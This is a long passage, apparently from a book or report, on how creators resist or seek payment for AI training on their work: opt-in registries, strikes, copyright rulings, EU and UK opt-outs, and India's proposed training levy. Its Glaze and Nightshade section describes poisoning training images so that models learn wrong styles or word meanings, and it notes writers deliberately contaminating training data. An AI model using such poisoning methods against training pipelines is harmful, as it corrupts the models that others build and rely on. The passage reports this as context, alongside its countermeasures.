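### Permission for each kind of use

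*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the default, so that companies may use only what people have agreed to. It also proposes that permission depend on what a customer asks the model to generate. In this design, one program identifies the people and works named in a prompt, and another looks them up in a registry of permissions. The model generates output only if the request meets every condition.

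Suppose somebody asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system refuses because she allows people to use her voice with their own songs but not with other people's. The song's absence from the registry would also be enough for it to refuse. Artists could limit permission to certain purposes or periods and withdraw it later. This would suit the programmer who wanted to reconsider as the tools improved, and the designer who feared political uses of his work.

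The design works much better for Grimes than for the illustrator. A prompt like "watercolour of a heron" names nobody, so the system has no one to ask, although the model may have learned from her picture. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that generic requests don't fit their scheme and that famous artists may gain the most from it. They work for Sony, whose music business owns many works that people would mention by name. The check also has to run on a company's servers, and anyone who downloads a model's weights could leave it out.

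### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists alter their pictures before publishing them, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. Of the 203 artists in Liu and colleagues' survey, 169 had taken some action against AI, and 71% of those had used Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago. Two of Glaze's creators, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, also worked on the survey and recruited participants through artists' networks, so Glaze users are probably over-represented.

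Glaze relies on a feature extractor, a network that describes a picture in numbers, as CLIP does. The program first makes a copy of the heron in a very different style, such as thick oil paint. It then looks for a slight change to the original that gives it nearly the same features as the copy:

choose *δ* to minimise |*Φ*(*x* + *δ*) − *Φ*(*y*)|², while keeping the visible change below *p*

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* is the copy in oils, *δ* is the change to the pixels, and *Φ* is the feature extractor. *p* limits how noticeable the change is to a person. The program finds *δ* in many small steps, as in training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

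Suppose *Φ* gave only four numbers, (2, 1, 0, 2) for the watercolour and (0, 3, 1, 2) for the copy in oils. The squared distance between them is 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. If the altered watercolour has the features (1, 2, 1, 2), the distance falls to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The altered picture still looks like a watercolour to a person, but a model fine-tuned on many such pictures would associate the artist with oils.

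Nightshade, which the same group released in 2024, uses a similar calculation to disguise a picture's subject instead of its style. It can give a picture of a dog the features of a cat while leaving the caption as "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures will learn the wrong meaning of the word. The group hopes to make scraped pictures so risky that companies will prefer to buy licences.

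Glaze and Nightshade both did well in their developers' tests. Artists judged that Glaze had disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and the figure stayed above 85% when the researchers tried countermeasures. Fewer than 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a single prompt.

In 2024, however, Robert Hönig and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, found that people with little expertise could get round Glaze and similar tools, and warned that the tools gave artists a false sense of security. The next year a team from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which detected nearly all the Nightshade pictures in its tests and could remove much of the protection. Artists can only use the protection available when they publish, so someone who saves a picture can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Glaze's makers acknowledge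 that it may not withstand future methods, but it can still deter casual imitation.

A little-known illustrator who draws herons has less to gain from Glaze than a famous artist does, because nobody is trying to copy her style by name. Nightshade might affect what a model learns about herons, but only if many other people who paint or photograph them used it too.

### Strikes and petitions

*Data Leverage* (2020) uses "data strike" to mean people withholding or deleting their data to pressure a technology company. Fan-fiction writers have done this by taking stories off public view, and some have written explicit stories to try to contaminate training data.

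In December 2022, artists on ArtStation protested against the promotion of AI-generated pictures beside their own. They filled the site's front page with copies of an image showing the letters "AI" behind a red prohibition sign. The protest took nothing away from AI developers, but it embarrassed a platform that depends on artists. Within days ArtStation offered a "NoAI" tag, though artists had to add it themselves. DeviantArt had conceded more a month earlier, when complaints led it to mark every picture on the site as off limits to AI datasets.

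Hollywood's unions had much more power because studios couldn't make most films and series without their members. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) treats these strikes as a model for people whose work becomes data, and credits the unions' organisation, clear demands and grasp of their own leverage. Their contracts included these terms:

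- **Writers' credit and pay.** AI output doesn't count as literary or source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or fee.
- **Writers' use of AI.** A studio can't force a writer to use AI, and must tell her if it gives her AI-generated material.
- **Actors' digital replicas.** A studio needs an actor's consent to use a digital replica, with a reasonably specific description of the purpose. If it makes the replica during her employment and uses it in scenes she would have performed, it generally pays her for the days of work it saved.

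The unions won far less on training. The writers' contract only preserves the guild's right to argue that training on its members' scripts is forbidden. SAG-AFTRA's strike against video-game companies ended in 2025 after nearly a year. It won performers the right to suspend their consent to new material made with their digital replicas during a strike, so companies can't use the replicas to continue production without them.

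Freelance illustrators can't easily copy this. They have no common employer, and American competition law generally stops independent contractors from agreeing on prices as a union would. Many have turned to public campaigns instead. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios, to protest a British plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. That May, over 400 artists and executives, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, backed a rule that would have made AI companies disclose which works they used. Parliament passed its data bill without the rule, but in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan.

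In January 2026, hundreds of American artists, including Scarlett Johansson, signed a statement called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". In March, about 10,000 authors contributed to *Don't Steal This Book*, which contained only their names. Such campaigns don't withhold any data, so any effect comes through politicians and public opinion. The British government's retreat suggests that they can help stop a proposal, but musicians still didn't get the disclosure rule they had asked for.

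### How many people would have to refuse

*Data Leverage* suggests estimating the effect of a data strike from learning curves, which show how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted such a curve to several hundred language models:

error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and assumes that people withhold text at random.

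| Text withheld | Tokens left (trillions) | Predicted error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 1.94 | – |
| 8% | 1.29 | 1.94 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.97 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 2.08 | 7.6% |

An increase of 1.8% would matter to a developer, because the same formula predicts a smaller increase, about 1.1%, from halving the size of the model. But half of all writers would have to withdraw their text to cause it, and the developer could offset some of the increase by training on the remaining text more than once. At the 8% withdrawal rate that Fan and colleagues measured, the effect would be hard to detect.

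Their experiments support this. A small model trained on all of FineWeb-Edu averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and one trained without the sites that had opted out averaged 42.8%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular sources, not of having less text. The tests also didn't measure the quality of the models' prose.

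In medicine, however, the model's knowledge improved noticeably when Fan and colleagues put back pages from sites that had opted out. A few specialist publishers may therefore have more leverage than a very large number of people whose work has close substitutes. If every illustrator with a heron picture withdrew it, a developer could still use photographs of herons, but it would have fewer examples of how people paint them. If only a few illustrators did so, the developer would lose little, just as it would if interchangeable archives bargained separately and one refused a deal.

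Large publishers have already used refusal as a bargaining position. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their blocks on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange, the owner of Stack Overflow. The programmers who wrote Stack Overflow's answers had no vote on lifting the block.

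## Copyright as a remedy for extraction

Large publishers can bargain by refusing to let AI companies use their work, partly because they own the copyrights. Training a model involves copying, and in most countries copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Creators and publishers have therefore relied mainly on copyright in their legal disputes with AI companies, although it addresses a narrower wrong than extraction.

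Copyright covers particular expression, such as the sentences of a novel or the lines and colours of the heron painting. It leaves facts, ideas, methods and styles free for anyone to use. If a company's model learns from thousands of watercolours how painters suggest mist, the company has gained something that no painter owns. Pasquinelli's general intellect, the knowledge a whole society has built up, has no owner a company could ask for permission.

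When a work is under copyright, the owner is often a company rather than the person who made it. Copyright law requires the owner's consent, so a newspaper that owns its staff's articles can license them for AI training even if the reporters who wrote them object.

Judges also have a different aim from the critics. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that copyright is above all about "preserving the incentive for human beings to create artistic and scientific works". The illustrator has already painted the heron, so her best argument under copyright concerns the pictures that she and others won't paint if AI ruins their market. Leanne Simpson's argument about reciprocity would apply even if the illustrator kept painting.

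### The four fair-use factors

In the United States, AI companies rely on fair use, a defence they have to prove. The Copyright Act lists four factors, which judges weigh together instead of counting how many favour each side.

Judges first consider the purpose of the copying, and they are more likely to accept a use if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. AI companies say that training copies are used only in a calculation and that no customer reads them. Rights holders point to the finished product, which produces articles or images for the same customers as the original works. A 2023 Supreme Court decision partly supported their argument. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The court decided that this use had much the same purpose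 as Goldsmith's photograph, so Warhol's new style didn't excuse it.

The second factor is the nature of the work. Novels and paintings get more protection than factual writing, which helps artists, but judges rarely give this factor much weight. The third is the amount copied. Developers copy whole works, which judges may allow if the purpose requires it. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan entire books for a search tool because users saw only snippets.

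The fourth factor, the effect on the market, is the most disputed because a creator can lose money in several ways. Customers might get her work from the model instead of buying it. She might lose the fee the company would have paid for permission to train. Or the company's customers might produce so many competing works that hers no longer sells, which is the theory of market dilution.

The claim about lost fees is partly circular. A company owes a fee only if the law requires permission, so a missing fee doesn't by itself prove that permission was needed. But in 1994 a federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because a clearing house already sold licences for such copying. News and book publishers can now point to licensing deals with AI companies in the same way.

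### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in June 2025. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23, and Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later.

| Factor | Anthropic's training | Anthropic's pirated library | Meta's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta |
| Nature of the works | Favours authors | Favours authors | Favours authors |
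| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Favours authors | Favours Meta, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, Judge Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative". His decision was easier because the writers suing Anthropic had not alleged that its chatbot gave users copies of their books. He dismissed their arguments about lost licence fees and the possibility of "an explosion of competing works".

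The judges differed over pirated sources. Alsup treated Anthropic's library of pirated books as a separate use from training and applied the four fair use factors to it separately. He also suggested that pirating a book one could have bought is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company trains on it and deletes it at once. In the same passage, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he adds that he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, since Anthropic had kept books it no longer meant to train on. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. He thought piracy could matter, for instance if Meta's downloading had helped the pirate sites, but the authors suing Meta offered no evidence that it had.

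Neither approach helps the illustrator much. A rule against piracy penalises a company for how it obtained a copy, and she had put her picture of a heron on a public website where any crawler could reach it. The rule helps novelists because people have to pay for their books.

No appeals court has reviewed either judge's conclusion about training. The settlement ended the Anthropic case, and Chhabria did not decide a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

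### Market dilution

Chhabria ruled for Meta but said that in most cases training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal. He called two of the authors' arguments "clear losers", because Llama could reproduce only small snippets of their books and because, he held, authors aren't entitled to the market for licensing books as training data. He thought a third might have won, but the authors had barely argued it.

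Chhabria explains dilution with biographies of Lyndon Johnson. If a company trains a model on copyrighted biographies and people use it to produce endless new ones, Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* will probably still sell because many people want that particular book, but less famous biographies of Johnson may not. He expects similar harm to typical romance and spy novels, and is less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. The theory would therefore most help little-known creators whose names no one types into a prompt, such as the illustrator.

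The market dilution argument also covers harm that other copyright arguments miss, because the competing books needn't copy a sentence from the novelist's. It appeals to critics of extraction mainly for this reason. The main objection is that copyright normally allows new works to compete with old ones, however much this harms existing authors. If a thousand people read her novel and wrote better ones, she would have no claim against any of them. Chhabria answers that one person with a model can produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the effort, so the usual balance between old and new authors no longer holds.

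Causation is also difficult to show. The earlier arithmetic about interchangeable archives suggests that removing a single novel from the training data would barely change the number of AI novels. The law partly solves this problem, because judges ask what would happen if everyone were free to do the same sort of copying, so they can consider the combined effect of copying all the novels. But models trained only on licensed works also compete with authors, so the copying causes only the extra competition that comes from using unlicensed books, and nobody has measured that well.

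Mass Law Blog infers from the opinion that future plaintiffs will have to show that the defendant's own model can and will produce full-length works in their genre, that these works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the originals. Meta had produced figures showing no drop in the authors' sales, while the authors relied mainly on press reports. Later research on self-published novels is much stronger evidence than press reports, but it relies on a detector that flags AI text without identifying whose model wrote it. According to a passage quoted by Ballard Spahr (2025), Chhabria would have sent the question to a jury if the authors had offered any usable evidence of dilution.

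Even a win for copyright holders wouldn't necessarily stop the training. Chhabria says that a company whose defence fails will often just have to pay for a licence. He calls it "ridiculous" to think such rulings would halt the technology, since companies expect to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it.

### The Westlaw appeal

The first American appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short notes to judges' opinions to explain the points of law. A start-up called ROSS wanted to build a rival search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's notes (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

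The court held that copying 2,243 of these notes was not fair use, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains its reasoning. ROSS's customers never saw the notes, but both companies wanted to help lawyers find relevant law, so the judges considered the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million public opinions, but it used Westlaw's notes because that was easier. The judges found that the largely factual nature of the notes slightly favoured ROSS. The amount copied and the effect on the market counted against it, because it had copied complete notes unnecessarily and meant to replace Westlaw.

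ROSS's software found existing passages rather than writing new ones, and the court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the decision as a general rule against training wherever a licensing market exists. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, more plausibly treats the decision as a warning. If other judges also consider the finished product as well as the training step, a company selling a news chatbot will find it harder to argue that its use of news articles is transformative. The comparison with ROSS is weaker for a general chatbot, which has many more purposes than a newspaper.

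Copyright was an odd remedy for extraction here, because it protected Thomson Reuters from a competitor without giving the editors who wrote its notes any say in how either company used their work. Those salaried editors were summarising opinions written by public judges, and Thomson Reuters has also trained its own AI search tool on the notes.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling a dozen or more lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, both sides asked him to rule without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. He had not ruled by 11 November and appears not to have done so by early December.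 The news publishers alone claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, makes the best case for training, although he filed his brief in support of neither party. He places training in a line of rulings about technologies that copy works to analyse them, including Google's book search and a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays. He argues that copying doesn't replace an author's work if it doesn't deliver her expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair unless it significantly harms the market.

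He gives the licensing deals little weight, because companies may sign them to get convenient access or avoid a lawsuit. He also calls internet-scale licensing impossible. That claim is convincing for bloggers and illustrators, whom a company may have no way of identifying, but much less so for The New York Times, which has already sold a licence to Amazon.

On dilution, Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". Pasquinelli and other critics of extraction could partly agree, since they too say that AI companies draw on a collective resource. But they would conclude that creators need a collective remedy, while Sag argues that judges shouldn't stretch copyright to supply one. He does accept that courts may in some circumstances count "indirect expressive substitution", in which a model's output replaces an author's expression without copying it directly.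 He also thinks a company's use of pirate sites may matter under the fourth factor, though not as a separate offence in the way Alsup treated it.

Publishers have made the opposite case in several lawsuits. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers, Media Groups Back Concord Music Group's Suit Against Anthropic* (2026) describes a brief from the Association of American Publishers, the Authors Guild and others in a case about song lyrics. The groups argue that training isn't transformative and that unlicensed copying interferes with a market in which AI companies already buy rights. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance argues that Alsup glossed over the effect on the market and misread the Warhol decision. Both organisations also filed briefs against OpenAI.

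Their evidence of deals is a good answer to the claim that nobody can license training data, at least for large collections, but a weaker answer to Sag's legal argument. If courts decide that training is transformative, rights holders can't create a right to payment by persuading some companies to pay.

The US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft. In its brief, the Justice Department argues that judges should consider training separately from any copies a model later produces, and that a broad duty to buy licences would harm American innovation, competition and national security. The US Copyright Office was more cautious in a draft report of May 2025, which accepted that market dilution could count against a company. The president dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the draft was released. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training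 in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the Supreme Court let her stay in office in June 2026 while she contests her removal, so the office may yet publish a final version. Neither the brief nor the draft report binds Stein. National security has no obvious place among the four fair use factors, though a judge may consider the public benefit of a use.

Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation told Stein that training OpenAI's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Neither side emphasises this distinction. Such answers cause many of the lost visits that worry websites. If Stein accepted the distinction, a news site could win compensation for the pages a chatbot copies into its answers, but not for the archive that OpenAI trained on.

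### Whether a model contains copies

Two European judgments, a week apart in November 2025, dealt with the trained model itself. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any took place in Britain, and argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights have never stored Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions that sometimes produced its watermark. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the infringing copy question.

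The royalty society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple requests. The regional court held that the models contained the lyrics, and that this amounted to reproduction even though the words existed only as numbers spread across the weights. European law covers copies "in any form", which the judges took to include forms that a computer has to decode. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers.

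The judgments conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA showed that the models reproduced particular lyrics, while Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion had stored its pictures. The experiments on memorisation also indicate that a model can store a few famous works and keep no recoverable trace of most others. A court could therefore apply the Munich reasoning to "Atemlos" and the London reasoning to the illustrator's heron. She would then have no claim over the finished model, however much her painting and thousands like it had contributed to its capabilities.

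Copyright is also limited by territory, as Getty's abandoned claim shows. National laws generally cover only copying within the country, so a company can train a model where the rules are loosest and offer it everywhere.

### Europe's opt-out and the plans to change it

The European Union sets out its copyright exceptions in legislation instead of leaving judges to weigh four factors. A 2019 directive permits text and data mining, the use of software to analyse works in bulk for patterns, trends and other information. One exception allows universities, museums and other qualifying bodies to copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and creators can't opt out of it. A broader one allows anyone, including companies, to do the same for any purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved the right. For work on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable.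 A company may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires.

Under EU rules, a company can copy an artist's picture for training without permission unless she has reserved her rights. A research group can copy it even then. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its caption. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. Kneschke's stock agency had forbidden automated downloading in its terms, but the appeals judges were not persuaded that software in 2021 could have read a ban written in ordinary prose. The case is a good example for critics who complain of data laundering, because companies later trained commercial models on LAION's list of images.

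Lawyers still dispute whether legislators who approved the exception in 2019 meant it to cover generative AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is based on the assumption that it can. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, wherever they train their models, and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary names only large datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, so the illustrator can't use it to find out whether her picture was included. In 2025, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice to rule on how the directive applies to chatbots.

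In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for fuller disclosure of the works used in training, fair payment for creators, and the application of EU copyright law to every model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose the legislation. Applying EU law to training abroad would close the gap that defeated Getty's main claim, though other countries may object to the EU regulating copying on their territory.

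Britain allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a commercial exception with an opt-out, close to the European one. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded to its consultation. Among those who used the online survey, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's plan. People who answer such surveys tend to feel strongly, so these figures don't measure public opinion. The government dropped its preference for the plan in March 2026 and has not settled on a replacement.

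### Who would gain from stronger copyright

Some of the firmest opponents of stronger copyright also criticize large AI companies. In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Giblin and the writer Cory Doctorow argue that a few companies stand between most creators and their audiences. Three record groups dominate music, for example. If the law gives a musician a new right, her label can demand it in her next contract. Doctorow compares giving creators more rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take.

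The argument also concerns who can buy licences. Google or Microsoft can afford them, while a university, a start-up or a volunteer project often can't. If licensing were mandatory, only a few AI companies could end up with access to the best material, which they would buy from a few media companies, and open datasets that outsiders can inspect could disappear. Legal costs could have a similar effect even without licences. ROSS closed in 2021, five years before the final ruling on its appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

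Access campaigners also fear harm to the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), two library associations and the Internet Archive supported ROSS in its appeal. One brief on that side, quoted in Legal Tech Monitor's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025), warned that the lower court's ruling would "expand private control over the law and increase the public's costs of access". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The companies that backed Thomson Reuters included Disney, Paramount and its main competitor, LexisNexis, according to LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media, and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025).

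Creators reply that they can't bargain without a right to refuse. HarperCollins had to ask its authors about AI and offer them half the fee because it could not assume it held those rights. Chhabria found that authors, rather than publishers, generally hold the rights to license books for AI training. That is important evidence against the claim that large companies always end up with the money, but it doesn't help staff journalists or musicians whose labels own their recordings, who have to rely on contracts and unions instead. SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds filed briefs against OpenAI, so organised workers evidently think copyright is worth having, even where studios own most of it.

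They also question whether free training data keeps the AI industry open. Developers pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and few people suggest that suppliers should give these away to help small companies compete. The industry became concentrated while companies were taking most of their data without paying. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supported the plaintiffs in New York, as Hendrix reports, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief on the same side.

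Meta's records support both arguments. The company discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, far more than most start-ups or universities could pay. It also estimated that generative AI would bring in at least $460 billion over ten years, so it could easily have afforded the books. But only one publisher gave Meta a price, and no organisation could license books from large numbers of authors at once. Meta gave up on licences after finding that a pirate library already held most of the books it had been negotiating for.

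## Collective payment, commons and Indigenous control of data

Some collective remedies would create the kind of organisation Meta couldn't find, one that licenses work from many authors at once. Others would replace bargaining with a levy, shared rules or public ownership. Both suit the critics' argument better than lawsuits do, because the critics say companies draw on a common resource. But any collective body has to make decisions for people who may disagree with it.

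| Remedy | Who decides | Who pays | Who receives | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy or mandatory licence | Legislators and a rate-setting body | AI developers | Registered creators and rights holders | Levies on recording equipment; a proposal for AI in India |
| Voluntary collective licence | A society of creators | Developers who choose to buy | The society's members | Songwriters in Sweden |
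| Rules for a commons | Whoever looks after the archive | Heavy commercial users | The archive | Wikimedia's paid service |
| Indigenous control | The people the data come from | Users, in money or other help | The community | Māori speech data |
| Public models | Public institutions | Taxpayers | Anyone who uses the model | Apertus in Switzerland |

### Levies and collective licences

In 1965 West Germany made manufacturers and importers of tape recorders pay a levy, because people were copying music at home and nobody could police it. Royalty societies share out the money. Britain has a related, government-funded scheme that pays authors for library loans. No author can receive more than £6,600 a year from it, so the most borrowed novelists don't take most of the money.

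Collective licences can also be voluntary. In September 2025 the Swedish songwriters' society STIM began licensing music for AI training, with the start-up Songfox as its first customer. STIM can refuse a company it distrusts, but a developer who thinks training is legal without a licence can decline to buy one.

India has proposed removing the choice on both sides. DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) is a working paper by a committee that the government's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade appointed. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay for works used in AI. The scheme would work like this:

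1. A developer may train on any copyrighted work that it has accessed lawfully, and the owner can't refuse.
2. Once the developer earns money from its model, it pays a percentage of its revenue to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. A government-appointed committee sets the percentage, which courts can review.
3. The collective divides the money among organisations that each represent one class of work, such as music.
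4. Each organisation pays its members, along with any non-members who have registered their works.

Most of the technology companies that the committee consulted wanted a general exception that would let them train for free, while the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected the free exception because it would leave creators powerless to seek payment. It also rejected an opt-out, because small creators often don't know they can object, can't tell whether a company has ignored them, and lose control of copies that circulate without their metadata. Research on opt-outs supports all three objections, but the committee's solution takes away everyone's right to refuse.

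Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented. It wanted AI developers to be able to train on public web pages for free unless the owner had opted out in machine-readable form. The *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, recommends much the same, along with commercial licences for private datasets.

Lawyers have raised more basic problems. The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* point out that Indian copyright law covers only copying in India, so a company could train its model elsewhere, pay nothing and still sell to Indians. The proposed royalty applies to worldwide revenue with no minimum threshold, so an Indian start-up with sales but no profit would owe money. The licence would also cover past training, while the requirement of lawful access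 would apply only to future training, so a company that had trained on pirated books could escape liability by paying.

The centre also expects more paywalls, since owners who can't refuse training may try to prevent lawful access instead. It suggests letting owners opt out of the licence, and argues that fewer would do so than under the European rule because those who stayed in would earn royalties.

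Arul George Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, questions whether the government can impose a licence for something that may already be legal. A radio station needs a licence because broadcasting a song without one infringes copyright, but it isn't clear that training an AI model does. He thinks the scheme is a tax on AI developers, and asks why the proceeds should go to copyright holders rather than society as a whole.

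Calling the payment a tax would solve the territorial problem, because a government can tax sales of AI services to its own residents wherever the company trained its model. The government also wouldn't have to show that training infringed anyone's copyright. The tax would raise less, because it would apply only to Indian revenue.

In July 2026 a Delhi High Court ruling strengthened Scaria's objection. ANI, a news agency, had asked for an interim injunction against OpenAI for training on its articles. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Justice Amit Bansal refused, finding provisionally that the training did not infringe copyright. The judge added that language models would be "economically unviable" if developers needed licences from multiple sources. A single blanket licence would avoid that difficulty, so his reasoning counts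 less against the committee's plan than it may seem to. Parliament could also still create a duty to pay.

It has not done so yet. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, an official said in December 2025 that a second working paper, on AI-generated works, would follow in about two months, after which the government was likely to amend the Copyright Act. The Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the second paper was still not ready.

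### What one illustrator would get

The Indian committee gave no estimate of what its licence would raise. Scaria expects large music labels and publishers to get the benefit and individual artists to get almost nothing. Whether he is right depends mainly on how the organisations divide the money. A simple levy pays each recipient

payment = *R* · *r* · (1 − *a*) · *s* / *n*

where *R* is the developers' yearly revenue, *r* the royalty rate, *a* the share that goes on administration, *s* the share set aside for pictures, and *n* the number of people or pictures that divide it.

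Suppose developers earn $50 billion a year and the levy is 1%, which raises $500 million. Administration takes 15%, leaving $425 million, and a fifth of that, $85 million, is set aside for pictures. The table compares three ways of dividing the $85 million, with invented but plausible numbers of claimants. The illustrator has registered 60 pictures and a stock agency 20 million.

| How the $85 million is divided | Illustrator | Agency |
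|---|---|---|
| Equally among 10 million registered makers | $8.50 | Nothing |
| Equally among 1 billion registered pictures | $5.10 | $1,700,000 |
| Equally among 100,000 people who make a living from pictures | $850 | Nothing |

Paying per picture produces the result Scaria fears. Paying per person is fairer to the illustrator but gives her only about the price of a sandwich. To pay each of the ten million makers $1,000 a year, the levy would have to raise about $59 billion, more than the developers' entire revenue. Limiting payment to professionals makes the payments large enough to matter, but then somebody must decide who counts as a professional, and hobbyists whose pictures helped train the models get nothing.

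Administration might cost more than 15%. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that the organisations could verify authorship and catch duplicates among so many works. Someone who had pinned the heron picture on Pinterest might register it before its creator did. The lawyers in the Anthropic settlement processed claims for more than 440,000 books, but books have ISBNs and copyright registrations, which most pictures online lack.

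One reply is to stop trying to pay people in proportion to what a company took. France requires its royalty societies to spend a quarter of the private-copying levy on cultural projects. On the same principle, the $85 million could fund 4,250 grants of $20,000. The artists who received grants would benefit more, but the rest would get nothing. In 2023 the computer scientists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier proposed a dividend for every resident, modelled on Alaska's payments to its residents from oil wealth. A dividend needs no register of works, but dividing the whole $500 million among US residents would give each about $1.50.

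### Rules for a commons

A levy leaves companies in control of the models and the data. In its June 2026 report on the cultural commons, IT for Change calls intellectual property reform "necessary but insufficient". It argues that copyright is poorly suited to collective knowledge, and that companies then use trade secrets and patents to enclose what they make from that knowledge. A Bot Populi article written to inform the report proposes that communities govern training data as a commons, with rules for consent or refusal, credit and sharing the benefits.

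A commons in this sense is a shared resource with rules limiting how much each person may take. Most material online has no such rules. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used this example to show that people can look after a shared resource without dividing it up or handing it to the state.

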